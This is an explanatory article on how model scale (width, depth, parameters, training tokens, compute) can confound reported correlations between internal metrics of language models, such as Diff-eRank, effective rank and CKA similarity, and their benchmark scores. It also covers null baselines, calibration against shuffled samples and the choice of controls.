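# Confounding by model scale when internal metrics appear to predict AI capability

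## What internal metrics measure and why model size can explain their link to benchmark scores

An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from a language model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it produces while reading a text) or the probabilities it gives to possible next words, without grading any answers. Several such metrics correlate with scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to measure capability. Larger models trained on more text also tend to score higher, and their weights and activations differ from those of smaller models in many measurable ways. The correlation may therefore be due to confounding, in which a third variable, here the model's scale, influences both quantities and makes them move together. If so, the metric may add no information about benchmark scores beyond what the model's size already provides.

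Benchmark questions leak into training data and developers tune their models towards popular tests, so a score can rise without much change in what the model can do elsewhere. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds for measuring a model's internal states alongside its scores. An internal metric that needs no test questions would be useful to anyone who distrusts benchmarks, provided it does not simply track the model's parameter count.

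### The Diff-eRank claim

A clear early example comes from *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers run a text through a trained model and an untrained copy with random weights. In each, they measure roughly how many independent directions the hidden states spread over. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Diff-eRank is the untrained figure minus the trained one. The researchers reason that training removes redundant variation from the hidden states, so a better model should show a bigger drop.

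They tried it on five models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The figures below are for PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning.

| OPT model | Diff-eRank | Accuracy on PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 4.647 | 0.619 |
| 1.3B | 6.294 | 0.714 |
| 2.7B | 6.774 | 0.733 |
| 6.7B | 6.950 | 0.756 |
| 13B | 7.267 | 0.767 |

Diff-eRank and accuracy both rise with each increase in model size. Diff-eRank also rises with each increase in two further families, OpenELM with four sizes and Cerebras-GPT with seven. Wei and colleagues conclude that Diff-eRank increases with model size and correlates well with loss and accuracy, and both statements are true of their data.

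Diff-eRank appears to add little information about accuracy once model size is known. Across the five models in the table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.997 with Diff-eRank and 0.988 with the logarithm of the parameter count, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Ranking the models by size alone also puts them in the correct order of accuracy. The small gap between the two correlations is probably due to curvature, since accuracy and Diff-eRank both flatten off among the larger models and the logarithm of size does not, but five models are too few to settle the matter.

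Diff-eRank and accuracy both fall as model size increases in only one case, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. From 2.7 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy drops from 0.370 to 0.360 and Diff-eRank drops from 2.338 to 2.280. More results like this would help show that the metric tracks accuracy independently of size, but one percentage point on a 500-question test is only five questions, which is well within the noise.

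Wei and colleagues treat growth with model size as a sign that the metric works. They computed it at different depths in the OPT models. As size increased, the metric fell at the first layer (from 73.07 to 41.83), showed no steady trend at the middle layer, and rose throughout only at the last layer, so they chose the last layer. That may well be the right layer, but a metric selected because it grows with size will correlate with anything else that grows with size, including benchmark scores.

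*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) uses the same metric to study compressed models and again describes it as increasing with model size. However, its four values (1.410, 2.140, 2.338 and 2.280) match to three decimal places those that Wei and colleagues gave for uncompressed OPT models on OpenBookQA, so they should not count as a second observation.

### Scale, scores and correlation

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The standard approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. "Scale" here means parameters, tokens and compute together.

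A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state, a vector whose length is the model's width. The hidden states of N tokens form a matrix with N rows, which most activation-based metrics summarise. Layer normalisation, which most designs apply in every layer, rescales a hidden state to a standard spread, so its direction carries more of the information than its magnitude. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

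Metrics of this kind began as tools for comparing parts of a single network. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers within a model and finds that some middle layer usually beats the last one on 32 text-embedding tasks, by up to 16%. Parameter count cannot explain that difference, because every layer belongs to the same model. It can become a confounder when researchers use the same metrics to compare models of different sizes.

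A benchmark score is usually the share of questions answered correctly. Some studies instead use loss on unseen text as their capability score, where lower loss is better. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 on that token.

Correlation measures how closely two such quantities move together. Pearson's r is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the order agrees, even if the relation is curved. The two can differ considerably. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how many distinguishable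 states a text passes through in a model, as a fraction of the number of layers. Over sixteen models, this fraction correlates with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at −0.640 by Pearson and −0.931 by Spearman, because the relation is steadily downward but far from straight.

Model size also correlates with benchmark scores, though more loosely than one might expect when the comparison includes models from many developers. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, compares parameter count with mean human-marked score over 17 models and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.56 and a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Both figures depend partly on estimated sizes for the proprietary models.

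### Effective rank, participation ratio and next-token entropy

The rank of a matrix counts the independent directions it uses, and it counts a barely used direction the same as a dominant one. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Any matrix has a list of singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give how strongly it stretches space along each of its own directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

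exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

the exponential of the entropy of those shares.

If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, they add up to 8, so their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The first two each contribute 0.347 to the entropy (0.5 × ln 2 and 0.25 × ln 4), and the last two each contribute 0.260 (0.125 × ln 8). The entropy is 1.213, so the effective rank is exp(1.213) = 3.36. This is lower than the matrix's ordinary rank of 4 because the singular values are unequal. Four equal values would give exactly 4, and a single dominant value would bring the effective rank closer to 1. Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the effective rank, because the shares stay the same.

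Studies compute effective rank from different matrices, so anyone comparing published values has to check which one was used. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, use the singular values of the unembedding matrix itself. Wei and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the hidden states, after centring each state and scaling it to unit length. Taking the covariance squares the singular values, so in the example the shares come from 16, 4, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 3.36 to 2.28 although the underlying data are the same. Some studies also divide the effective rank by its largest possible value, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and others leave it as a count.

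The participation ratio is closely related to effective rank. It is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions), divided by the sum of their squares. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 64/22, or 2.91, which is lower than their effective rank because squaring gives the larger eigenvalues more weight. Next-token entropy measures the spread of the model's prediction, as −Σ p ln p over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the model is certain of one token and 0.69 when it divides its probability evenly between two tokens.

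No benchmark answer enters any of these formulas. If they correlate with capability, something outside the formulas has to be responsible.

### How scale can produce the correlation on its own

Model scale is the obvious candidate for a confounder because it influences both the score and the metric. Bigger models trained on more text predict better, and wider matrices and longer training alter how a model spreads its activity over the available directions. Metric and score will therefore correlate even if neither affects the other. If the relations are linear, metric and score each correlate with log parameter count at 0.9, and nothing else connects them, then they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which many researchers would consider a strong result.

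Gahtan and colleagues tested five Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and found that their depth measure correlates with MMLU at −0.896. They call this "co-movement along a shared scaling axis" and decline to claim that the measure predicts anything beyond what parameter count or depth does, since both also change across the five models.

The data from Chakraborty and colleagues are less one-sided. They profiled eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.85 between the lowest next-token entropy a model reaches and its log parameter count. If benchmark scores also correlated with log parameter count at 0.85, size alone would produce a correlation of −0.72 between entropy and score. Seven of the nine correlations they report between internal metrics and benchmarks lie between −0.65 and −0.75, which so far looks like confounding by size.

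Model size is a weaker explanation for the same paper's other two metrics. Participation ratio correlates with log parameter count at only −0.51 and effective rank at −0.41. If size were the only link between these metrics and a benchmark, their correlations with it could be no stronger than that, even if the benchmark followed size perfectly. Yet at least four of the six correlations between these two metrics and the benchmarks must fall between −0.65 and −0.75, so parameter count does not account for them. This evidence is weak, because with eight models the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.70 runs from −0.94 to about zero, and five of the eight are Qwen models, so the pattern could reflect one developer's practices. Still, confounding by size is a hypothesis to test in each case.

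Whether a metric appears to add information beyond size also depends on how size is measured, as the Diff-eRank figures show when the OpenELM and Cerebras-GPT models are ranked together. OpenELM's smallest model, with 270 million parameters, has a Diff-eRank of 114.76 and an average accuracy of 0.618 on two benchmarks. Cerebras-GPT's largest, with 13 billion, has a lower Diff-eRank (77.78) but a higher accuracy (0.706), so ranking by the metric puts this pair in the wrong order. Across all eleven models, however, Diff-eRank has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, compared with 0.78 for parameter count. A tester who compared only these correlations would conclude prematurely that the metric adds information beyond size.

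Diff-eRank's advantage over parameter count disappears once we account for training data. Cerebras trained its models on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Apple trained every OpenELM size on about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is thousands of tokens per parameter for the smallest. Ranking the eleven models by estimated compute (parameters multiplied by tokens) gives a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, with only one pair of neighbours out of order. Diff-eRank tracked accuracy better than parameter count did because it separated the heavily trained OpenELM models from the lightly trained Cerebras ones, and estimated compute separates them better.

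Model size could also explain the results of newer metrics. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's weights by which output tokens they promote or suppress, then measures how much of the weights the group averages fail to reproduce. Across 48 models, this measure has a Spearman correlation of 0.904 with the ranking on five benchmarks. The paper runs several checks, including random groupings and a version that ignores the output tokens, but none compares the metric with parameter count. The models range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size alone could in principle reach a correlation of 0.904, even though 21 of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and size does little to distinguish them. A predictor that treated those 21 as exact ties and ordered everything else correctly would reach 0.96. Whether parameter count comes anywhere near that on these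 models is unknown but would be easy to check.

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on the benchmark answers. The models' benchmark ranks rose but their ranks on the metric hardly changed, which the researchers present as evidence that the metric is stable. This is an advantage over a contaminated benchmark, but parameter count would also pass the test perfectly, because this kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters.

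### Three questions about one correlation

Papers in this area often run together three questions that need different evidence.

A plain correlation is enough to show whether a metric tracks capability, and Diff-eRank does track accuracy within each of the model families that Wei and colleagues tested. That correlation would be enough for someone who knew nothing else about the model, but few people are in that position. Anyone who can compute the effective rank of a model's weights has the weights and can count them. The exception is a metric that needs only next-token probabilities, which an outsider might obtain from a closed model whose developer keeps its size secret.

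An internal metric adds information beyond scale only if models of the same size and training budget, but with different values of the metric, also differ in capability. A correlation across models of different sizes cannot show this, however high it is. The researcher has to hold scale fixed, remove its contribution with a partial correlation, or test whether adding the metric to the scale variables improves predictions for new models. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between the metric and the scores after subtracting from each the part that scale predicts. Wei and colleagues report a small check at fixed model size, in which they continued training OPT-1.3B on Wikipedia text. Diff-eRank rose from 2.140 to 2.161, then fell to 2.156 once the model began to overfit. Accuracy rose from 0.332 to 0.340, then fell to 0.336. The two moved in the same direction, but this is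 one model, and the accuracy changes are less than a percentage point. The number of training tokens also increased, so the check did not hold every part of scale fixed.

Finding out whether changing a metric would change capability requires experiments that alter one thing at a time. Kulkarni and colleagues ran such experiments on small models in the Pythia family, which get worse towards the end of a long training run. The effective rank of their unembedding matrix collapses at about the same time, so earlier researchers had blamed the collapse for the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model that matched the 14-million-parameter Pythia in everything except the arrangement of its attention step. Its performance did not decline, and its effective rank did not collapse. They then trained a version on fewer tokens with a small batch size (the amount of text processed between weight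 updates). Its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss did not get worse. Low effective rank therefore isn't enough to cause the decline, at least in models this small. In a wider set of 108 models, they found that effective rank depends strongly on batch size and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Those settings can also affect performance, so training choices can act as confounders even when every model has the same number of parameters.

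The last two questions can have different answers. A metric might improve predictions among models of equal scale because it reflects a developer's poor choice of batch size, yet have no effect on capability itself. Conversely, if larger models predict better because training compresses their hidden states more, Diff-eRank would be a mediator, a step on the path from scale to capability, and changing it would change capability substantially. But if scale completely determined its value, an evaluator who already knew the scale would learn nothing new from it.

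## Checking whether the metric changes with width and depth by construction

Some internal metrics change with a model's size even before training. Wider models have longer hidden states and deeper models have more layers, and either can increase a metric simply because of how it is calculated. Because larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks, such a metric would correlate with scores even if it were computed on untrained copies of the models. This kind of confounding is the easiest to check for, since the check needs no benchmark results and often takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

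### Effective rank has a ceiling that depends on width

Effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions a matrix uses, cannot exceed the matrix's number of singular values. For a matrix of hidden states, that number is at most the smaller of the sample count and the model's width. *RankMe* (2022), which uses effective rank to judge image models without labels, takes 25,600 samples, far more than the width of most models, so the maximum score is usually the model's width. If models of width 768 and 4,096 both spread their hidden states evenly over half of the available directions, they score 384 and 2,048, a difference due entirely to width.

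The audio models in *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) range in width from 256 to 1,536, so the ceiling is six times higher for the widest than for the narrowest. The two largest models are both 1,536 wide, but one has 12 layers and the other has 24. The ceiling cannot explain a difference in the metric between those two, so pairs like them are worth looking for when testing a metric.

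Using a small sample removes most of the effect of width, but not all. With 30 tokens, the effective rank cannot exceed 30 in any model, but random vectors overlap less in a wider space, so their effective rank comes closer to 30. For N independent random vectors of width d, with N smaller than d, the effective rank of the covariance matrix is roughly N × exp(−N/2d). This matters for Diff-eRank, which Wei and colleagues compute for each text and then average. The OPT models in their study have widths from 768 to 5,120. For a text of 30 tokens, the formula gives 29.4 at the smallest width and 29.9 at the largest, a rise of about 0.5, whereas Diff-eRank on PIQA rose by 2.6. For 100 tokens, the formula gives a rise of 5.3, twice the observed rise. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because hidden states in an untrained transformer are not independent random vectors. Even so,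 they are reason enough for a Diff-eRank study to report the length of its texts.

Diff-eRank already subtracts the trained model's effective rank from that of an untrained copy, but this removes the effect of width only if width adds the same amount to both. Suppose training halves the effective rank in two models, from 700 to 350 in the narrow one and from 3,600 to 1,800 in the wide one. The proportional change is the same, but Diff-eRank is 350 for the narrow model and 1,800 for the wide one.

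Dividing by the ceiling can create the opposite problem, a metric that falls with size by construction. If a body of text requires about 300 directions in every model, the normalised score is 0.39 at width 768 and 0.07 at width 4,096. The depth measure of Gahtan and colleagues divides a count of distinguishable states by the number of layers, so it would also fall as models got deeper if the count stayed constant. It seems safest to report both the raw and normalised versions and to be suspicious of any result that holds in only one.

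### Vector lengths grow with the square root of width

Layer normalisation gives the entries of a hidden state a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squares of d such entries add up to d, so the vector has length √d, which is 64 at width 4,096 and about 90.5 at width 8,192, whatever the model has learned. Distances also grow with √d. Two such vectors at right angles are about 90.5 apart in the narrower model and 128 apart in the wider one.

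Any metric built from raw lengths or distances at this point therefore rises by 41% when the width d doubles. Dividing by √d removes this effect. Here it gives every token in every model a length of exactly 1, so the raw length contained no information except the width. Most models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which makes the length depend on training too, but the length still includes the factor of √d.

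### Chance similarity between two models

These artefacts have mattered most in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even when one network was trained only on text and another only on images. Part of their evidence was an internal metric, the similarity between a language model's hidden states and those of vision models, which appeared to increase with the language model's capability.

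At the machine-learning conference ICML, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of this trend could come from width and depth. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, which makes 204 pairs of models. They used two main kinds of similarity measure:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a spectral measure. It checks whether pairs of samples that are close or far apart in one model are equally close or far apart in the other, and it equals 1 when the two arrangements match up to rotation and overall size.
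- Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes the k samples closest to each sample in each model, and gives the share that the two lists have in common.

Each metric has a null baseline, the value it takes when there is nothing to find. CKA uses the covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. If the models are unrelated, every true covariance is zero, but sampling noise makes the estimates from n samples nonzero. If the coordinates have unit variance, each estimate has an average square of 1/(n−1). Models of widths d₁ and d₂ have d₁ × d₂ such covariances, so the squares add up to d₁d₂/(n−1) on average. CKA divides this sum by a measure of each model's own spread, so its baseline grows as d/n, the ratio of width to sample size.

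That approximation holds while width is small compared with the number of samples. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average chance CKA, √(PR₁ × PR₂)/(n−1), where n is the number of samples and PR is each model's participation ratio over them. For random features with no preferred direction, this is about d/(n+d), where d is the width. With 1,024 samples, two unrelated models with such features would have a CKA of about 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. Real hidden states use far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so their baseline is usually lower and can't be calculated from width alone.

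Nearest-neighbour overlap has a baseline of k/(n−1), where k is the number of neighbours listed for each sample and n is the number of samples, because any sample on one model's list has that chance of being on an unrelated model's list. This baseline does not depend on width, and with k = 10 and n = 1,024 it is 0.0098.

Width can inflate CKA even when the two models are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a shared signal, CKA measured on a fixed sample tends to 1 as width increases, even if its true value is 0.25. Raw CKA also rose with width when they fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks. However, representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two models' lists of pairwise distances, had a baseline near zero at every width they tried.

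### Searching more layers raises the maximum

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they commonly compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. The more pairs they search, the higher the maximum will be by luck. Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated models, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

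where μ is the average chance similarity, σ describes how much the chance scores fluctuate and C is a constant.

Comparing two 32-layer models means searching 1,024 layer pairs, and comparing two 80-layer models means searching 6,400. The square root of the natural logarithm of the number of pairs is 2.63 in the first search and 2.96 in the second, so the term added to μ is about 12% larger for the deeper models. The increase is the same for a metric that takes the best single layer of one model, because squaring the number of candidates doubles its logarithm at both depths and leaves the ratio unchanged.

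The twelve per cent increase applies only to this term, not to the whole score. If σ is 0.01 and the constant is close to √2, as in the main term of their proof, the term rises from 0.037 to 0.042. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than M. Depth is probably a bigger problem in combination with width, because deeper models tend to be wider, and the search then picks the maximum from scores that width has already inflated.

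### Calibrating against shuffled samples

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure and needs no formula for the baseline. For a study that reports the best layer pair, it goes as follows.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers, with each caption matched to its own image, and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the samples of one model, so that captions no longer match their images. Recompute every layer pair using that same shuffle in all layers, and take the maximum again. Do this at least 200 times.
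3. Put the real maximum and the shuffled ones in a single list and sort it. For a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the value 95% of the way up, which with 200 shuffles is the 191st of 201.
4. Subtract τ from the real maximum, divide by 1 − τ, and replace any negative result with 0. A perfect match still gets 1.

Suppose a narrow model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and a wide model scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.65. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.14, so calibration reverses their ranking.

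Step 2 has to include taking the maximum over layer pairs. When the researchers calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest result, the score still rose with depth in synthetic models that had nothing in common. Shuffling also assumes that the samples are interchangeable. If several samples come from the same document or show the same object, the shuffle has to account for those groups.

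Calibration affected the two kinds of measure very differently. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language models' performance ranking. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other, and the researchers computed it on a smaller set of models.

| Similarity measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
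| CKA, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears, though not entirely, since 0.45 is not zero, while agreement about local neighbourhoods stays. The growth of global similarity with capability is what they found to weaken, and all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The evidence is thinner than 204 pairs would suggest, because the pairs involve only 12 language models.

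### Disputes over what the calibration showed

In a September follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap mixes up two differences. CKA is global and depends on distances, whereas neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which samples are close. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It connects each model's samples in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, and counts the links that the two trees share. On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability.

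They then gave less weight to a shared link when its length differed between the two models. Under a mild version of this penalty, the local and global measures kept 86% and 83% of their original values, and under a strict one they kept about 6% each. They acknowledge that a stricter test is bound to lower the score, but the rise with capability also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. This suggests that as models become more capable, they group samples more similarly, but the distances between samples converge much less.

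The claim about global structure looks weaker than the claim about distances, because tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap. The two have a Spearman correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Shi and colleagues found that this is because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the trees shared.

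Shi and colleagues also found a fault in the calibration. The threshold τ is set by the layer pair with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair with the highest real similarity. One layer with unusually spread-out hidden states can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model. Across three sizes of LLaMA-1, calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend fell from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they studied.

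This leaves global convergence an open question. Three sizes of LLaMA-1 are too few to establish a trend, but the direction of the BLOOMZ and Pythia results fits the explanation. Unbiased CKA has a baseline of zero at every layer pair, so calibration should change it little, and Shi and colleagues found that its trend moved by at most 0.06. That is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table. The discrepancy may be partly because one paper measured the trend across all the language models and the other measured it within families.

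Neighbour overlap has its own weaknesses, including sensitivity to sample size. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10. When they enlarged the sample pool from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. In a pool of one million, better language models no longer had higher overlap. The trend returned when they scaled k with the pool, at one neighbour per hundred samples. With 1,024 samples, ten nearest neighbours are therefore a fairly coarse grouping.

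Preprocessing can matter as much. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each hidden state to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend of neighbour overlap with model size at the middle layer of BLOOMZ changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Even a measure whose baseline doesn't depend on width can therefore show opposite trends under two reasonable ways of preparing the data.

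### Running the check on another metric

The same checks, with some changes, apply to metrics that describe a single model. The first step is to work out from the formula how the metric changes when width, depth or vocabulary size doubles and nothing else changes. Next-token entropy, for example, depends on vocabulary size. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens, so its entropy is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 for 50,000 tokens and 11.9 for 150,000. The next step is to normalise the metric for any such dependence and keep the raw value alongside the normalised one.

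Every model should process the same number of tokens. Giving every model the same text doesn't guarantee this, because different developers' models split text into tokens differently. For metrics that count directions, the number of tokens should be several times the width of the widest model. Otherwise, the sample size will cap the metric in some models and the width will cap it in others. Neighbour measures should use the same k and the same pool for every model, and preprocessing should be identical.

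The next step is to compute the metric on representations that lack the structure it is meant to detect. Shuffling the samples, as in the calibration above, works only for metrics that compare two sets of representations. It doesn't change effective rank, because reordering the rows of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. One alternative is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the tokens, which preserves the spread of each coordinate but breaks the correlations between them.

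The other is an untrained copy with the same architecture, processing the same tokens. It should use the developer's initialization recipe, since some recipes make the initial weights smaller in wider or deeper models. Several random seeds are better than one. The tester can then correlate the untrained copies' values with the trained models' benchmark scores. If that correlation is about as high as the one for the trained values, architecture alone can explain the published result. If the untrained values are about the same at every model size, the artefact is probably small.

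The results on LLaMA-1 suggest that it is safer to choose the layer before looking at the scores, at the same relative depth in every model, than to search all the layers and correct afterwards. Researchers who must search should repeat the whole search on the shuffled or untrained version. Trying many different metrics creates a similar problem, which needs its own correction.

Even a metric that passes this check may be comparable only across some models. *RankMe* advises using its score only to compare runs of the same training method, because other things besides rank affect performance.

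### Effects of scale that come through training

None of these checks can remove an effect of scale that works through learning. An untrained copy shows only how the architecture affects the metric. A larger network can also learn more from its data, which can change both the metric and the benchmark score.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives a likely example of model size changing a metric through training rather than by construction. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together to give matching pictures and captions similar representations. The study crossed five image network sizes with six text network sizes and measured effective rank on a fixed sample of 25,600 images. Enlarging the text network substantially raised the effective rank of the image representations, whereas enlarging the image network had little effect. If the image representations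 all had the same width, the limit that width places on effective rank cannot explain the increase, and the text network's size must have changed what the image network learned. Calibration would rightly leave this effect in place because it is a real property of the trained model, even though it is still an effect of size.

The neighbour overlap that survived calibration has a baseline that does not depend on width, so its correlation of 0.84 with language-model performance is not a by-product of wider hidden states. But performance generally improves with size within the model families that Gröger and colleagues used, and their calibration does not hold size fixed. This overlap, too, could be real and come entirely from learning, yet add nothing to a prediction of performance from parameter count and training data.

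## Deciding what counts as scale and what to hold constant

To remove an effect of scale that works through training, researchers have to compare models of equal scale or adjust for scale statistically. Either way, they must first decide what scale includes. Parameter count is the usual choice, since many model names include it. But two models with the same parameter count can differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in how their developers modified them afterwards. Any of these differences can change both the metric and the benchmark score.

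### Confounders, mediators and rival predictors

Each part of scale is a potential confounder. For example, more training text changes the weights that the metric describes and also raises the capability score.

Other variables may mediate the metric's effect on the score. Suppose spreading hidden states over more directions helps a model predict the next word, and better prediction helps it answer questions. Holding prediction quality constant would then remove the effect under study and make an important metric appear useless.

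A rival predictor is another measurement that an evaluator could use instead of the metric, such as the score on a different benchmark. Holding it constant reveals little about causes, but it shows whether the metric is worth computing for someone who already has the other measurement.

Any choice a developer makes before the weights are final can affect a metric computed from those weights, so it is a potential confounder. Measurements of the finished model, such as its loss, result from the weights, as the metric does.

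| Variable | Role | Question answered by holding it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Confounder | Does the metric track scores among models of equal size? |
| Active parameters (those used for any one token) | Confounder | Does it track scores among models that do equal computation per token? |
| Training tokens | Confounder | Does it track scores among models that read equal amounts of text? |
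| Training compute | Confounder | Does it track scores among models that took equal computation to train? |
| Data quality | Confounder, often unmeasured | Does it help someone who knows what the model trained on? |
| Distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) | Confounder | Does it track scores among models that had no such teacher? |
| Post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after the main text-prediction phase) | Confounder for a metric of the final model, mediator for a metric of the base model | Does it track scores among models at the same stage of training? |
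| Loss | Mediator or rival predictor | Does it help someone who knows how well the model predicts text? |

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3 235B A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, but only about 22 billion are active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so using the total in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens would overstate this model's compute by a factor of nearly 11.

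Whether total or active parameters predict capability better probably depends on the capability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,311 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, the logarithm of total parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, while the logarithm of active parameters explained 41%. Li attributes this to models storing facts across all their experts. Reasoning ability may correlate more closely with active parameters, so a tester whose sample includes mixture-of-experts models should record both counts.

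When compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of parameters and tokens plus a constant, so it adds nothing to a regression that already includes both. Controlling for compute alone makes a stronger assumption, that models trained with equal compute are equal in scale. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 70 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens both take 8.4 × 10²² operations, but the larger model is likely to be much wider, and any metric that depends on width would then differ between them.

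### Why parameter count alone is too thin a control

Models of a given size have improved quickly on reasoning benchmarks. Li collected developers' published scores for 30 open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and predicted the scores from log parameter count and release date. Parameter count alone explained only 52% of the variance in scores. At a fixed size, scores rose by about two percentage points a month, so two models with 33 billion parameters released a year apart would differ by about 24 points on average.

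Any metric that has drifted over the same years will therefore correlate with GPQA scores at fixed size. Vocabularies have generally grown, for instance, so a metric that depends on vocabulary size could appear to add information about reasoning. Scores at fixed size drift more slowly on some other benchmarks, at 0.58 points a month on MMLU and close to zero on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, although the SimpleQA figure comes from ten models. Release date is a crude but easy extra control.

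Controlling for training tokens and tuning as well can still leave much of the variation between models unexplained. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from five families on stories about mistaken beliefs. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is watching or while he is away. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket" as the place John would look.

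They then predicted each model's accuracy from log parameter count, log training tokens and whether the model had instruction tuning. Together these explained 44% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.44). Only parameter count had a statistically significant coefficient, and each tenfold increase was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters had the highest accuracy, 74.5%, although the sample also included OLMo 2 models with 32 billion.

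Some of the other 56% is noise, so an internal metric could not explain all of it. With 192 stories, an accuracy near the average of 56.4% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the stories are variations on only 12 scenarios. Differences in data and training methods could still explain much of the rest.

A much larger sample gives a similar result. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. The three variables together left between 32% and 47% of the variation unexplained, depending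 on the sample.

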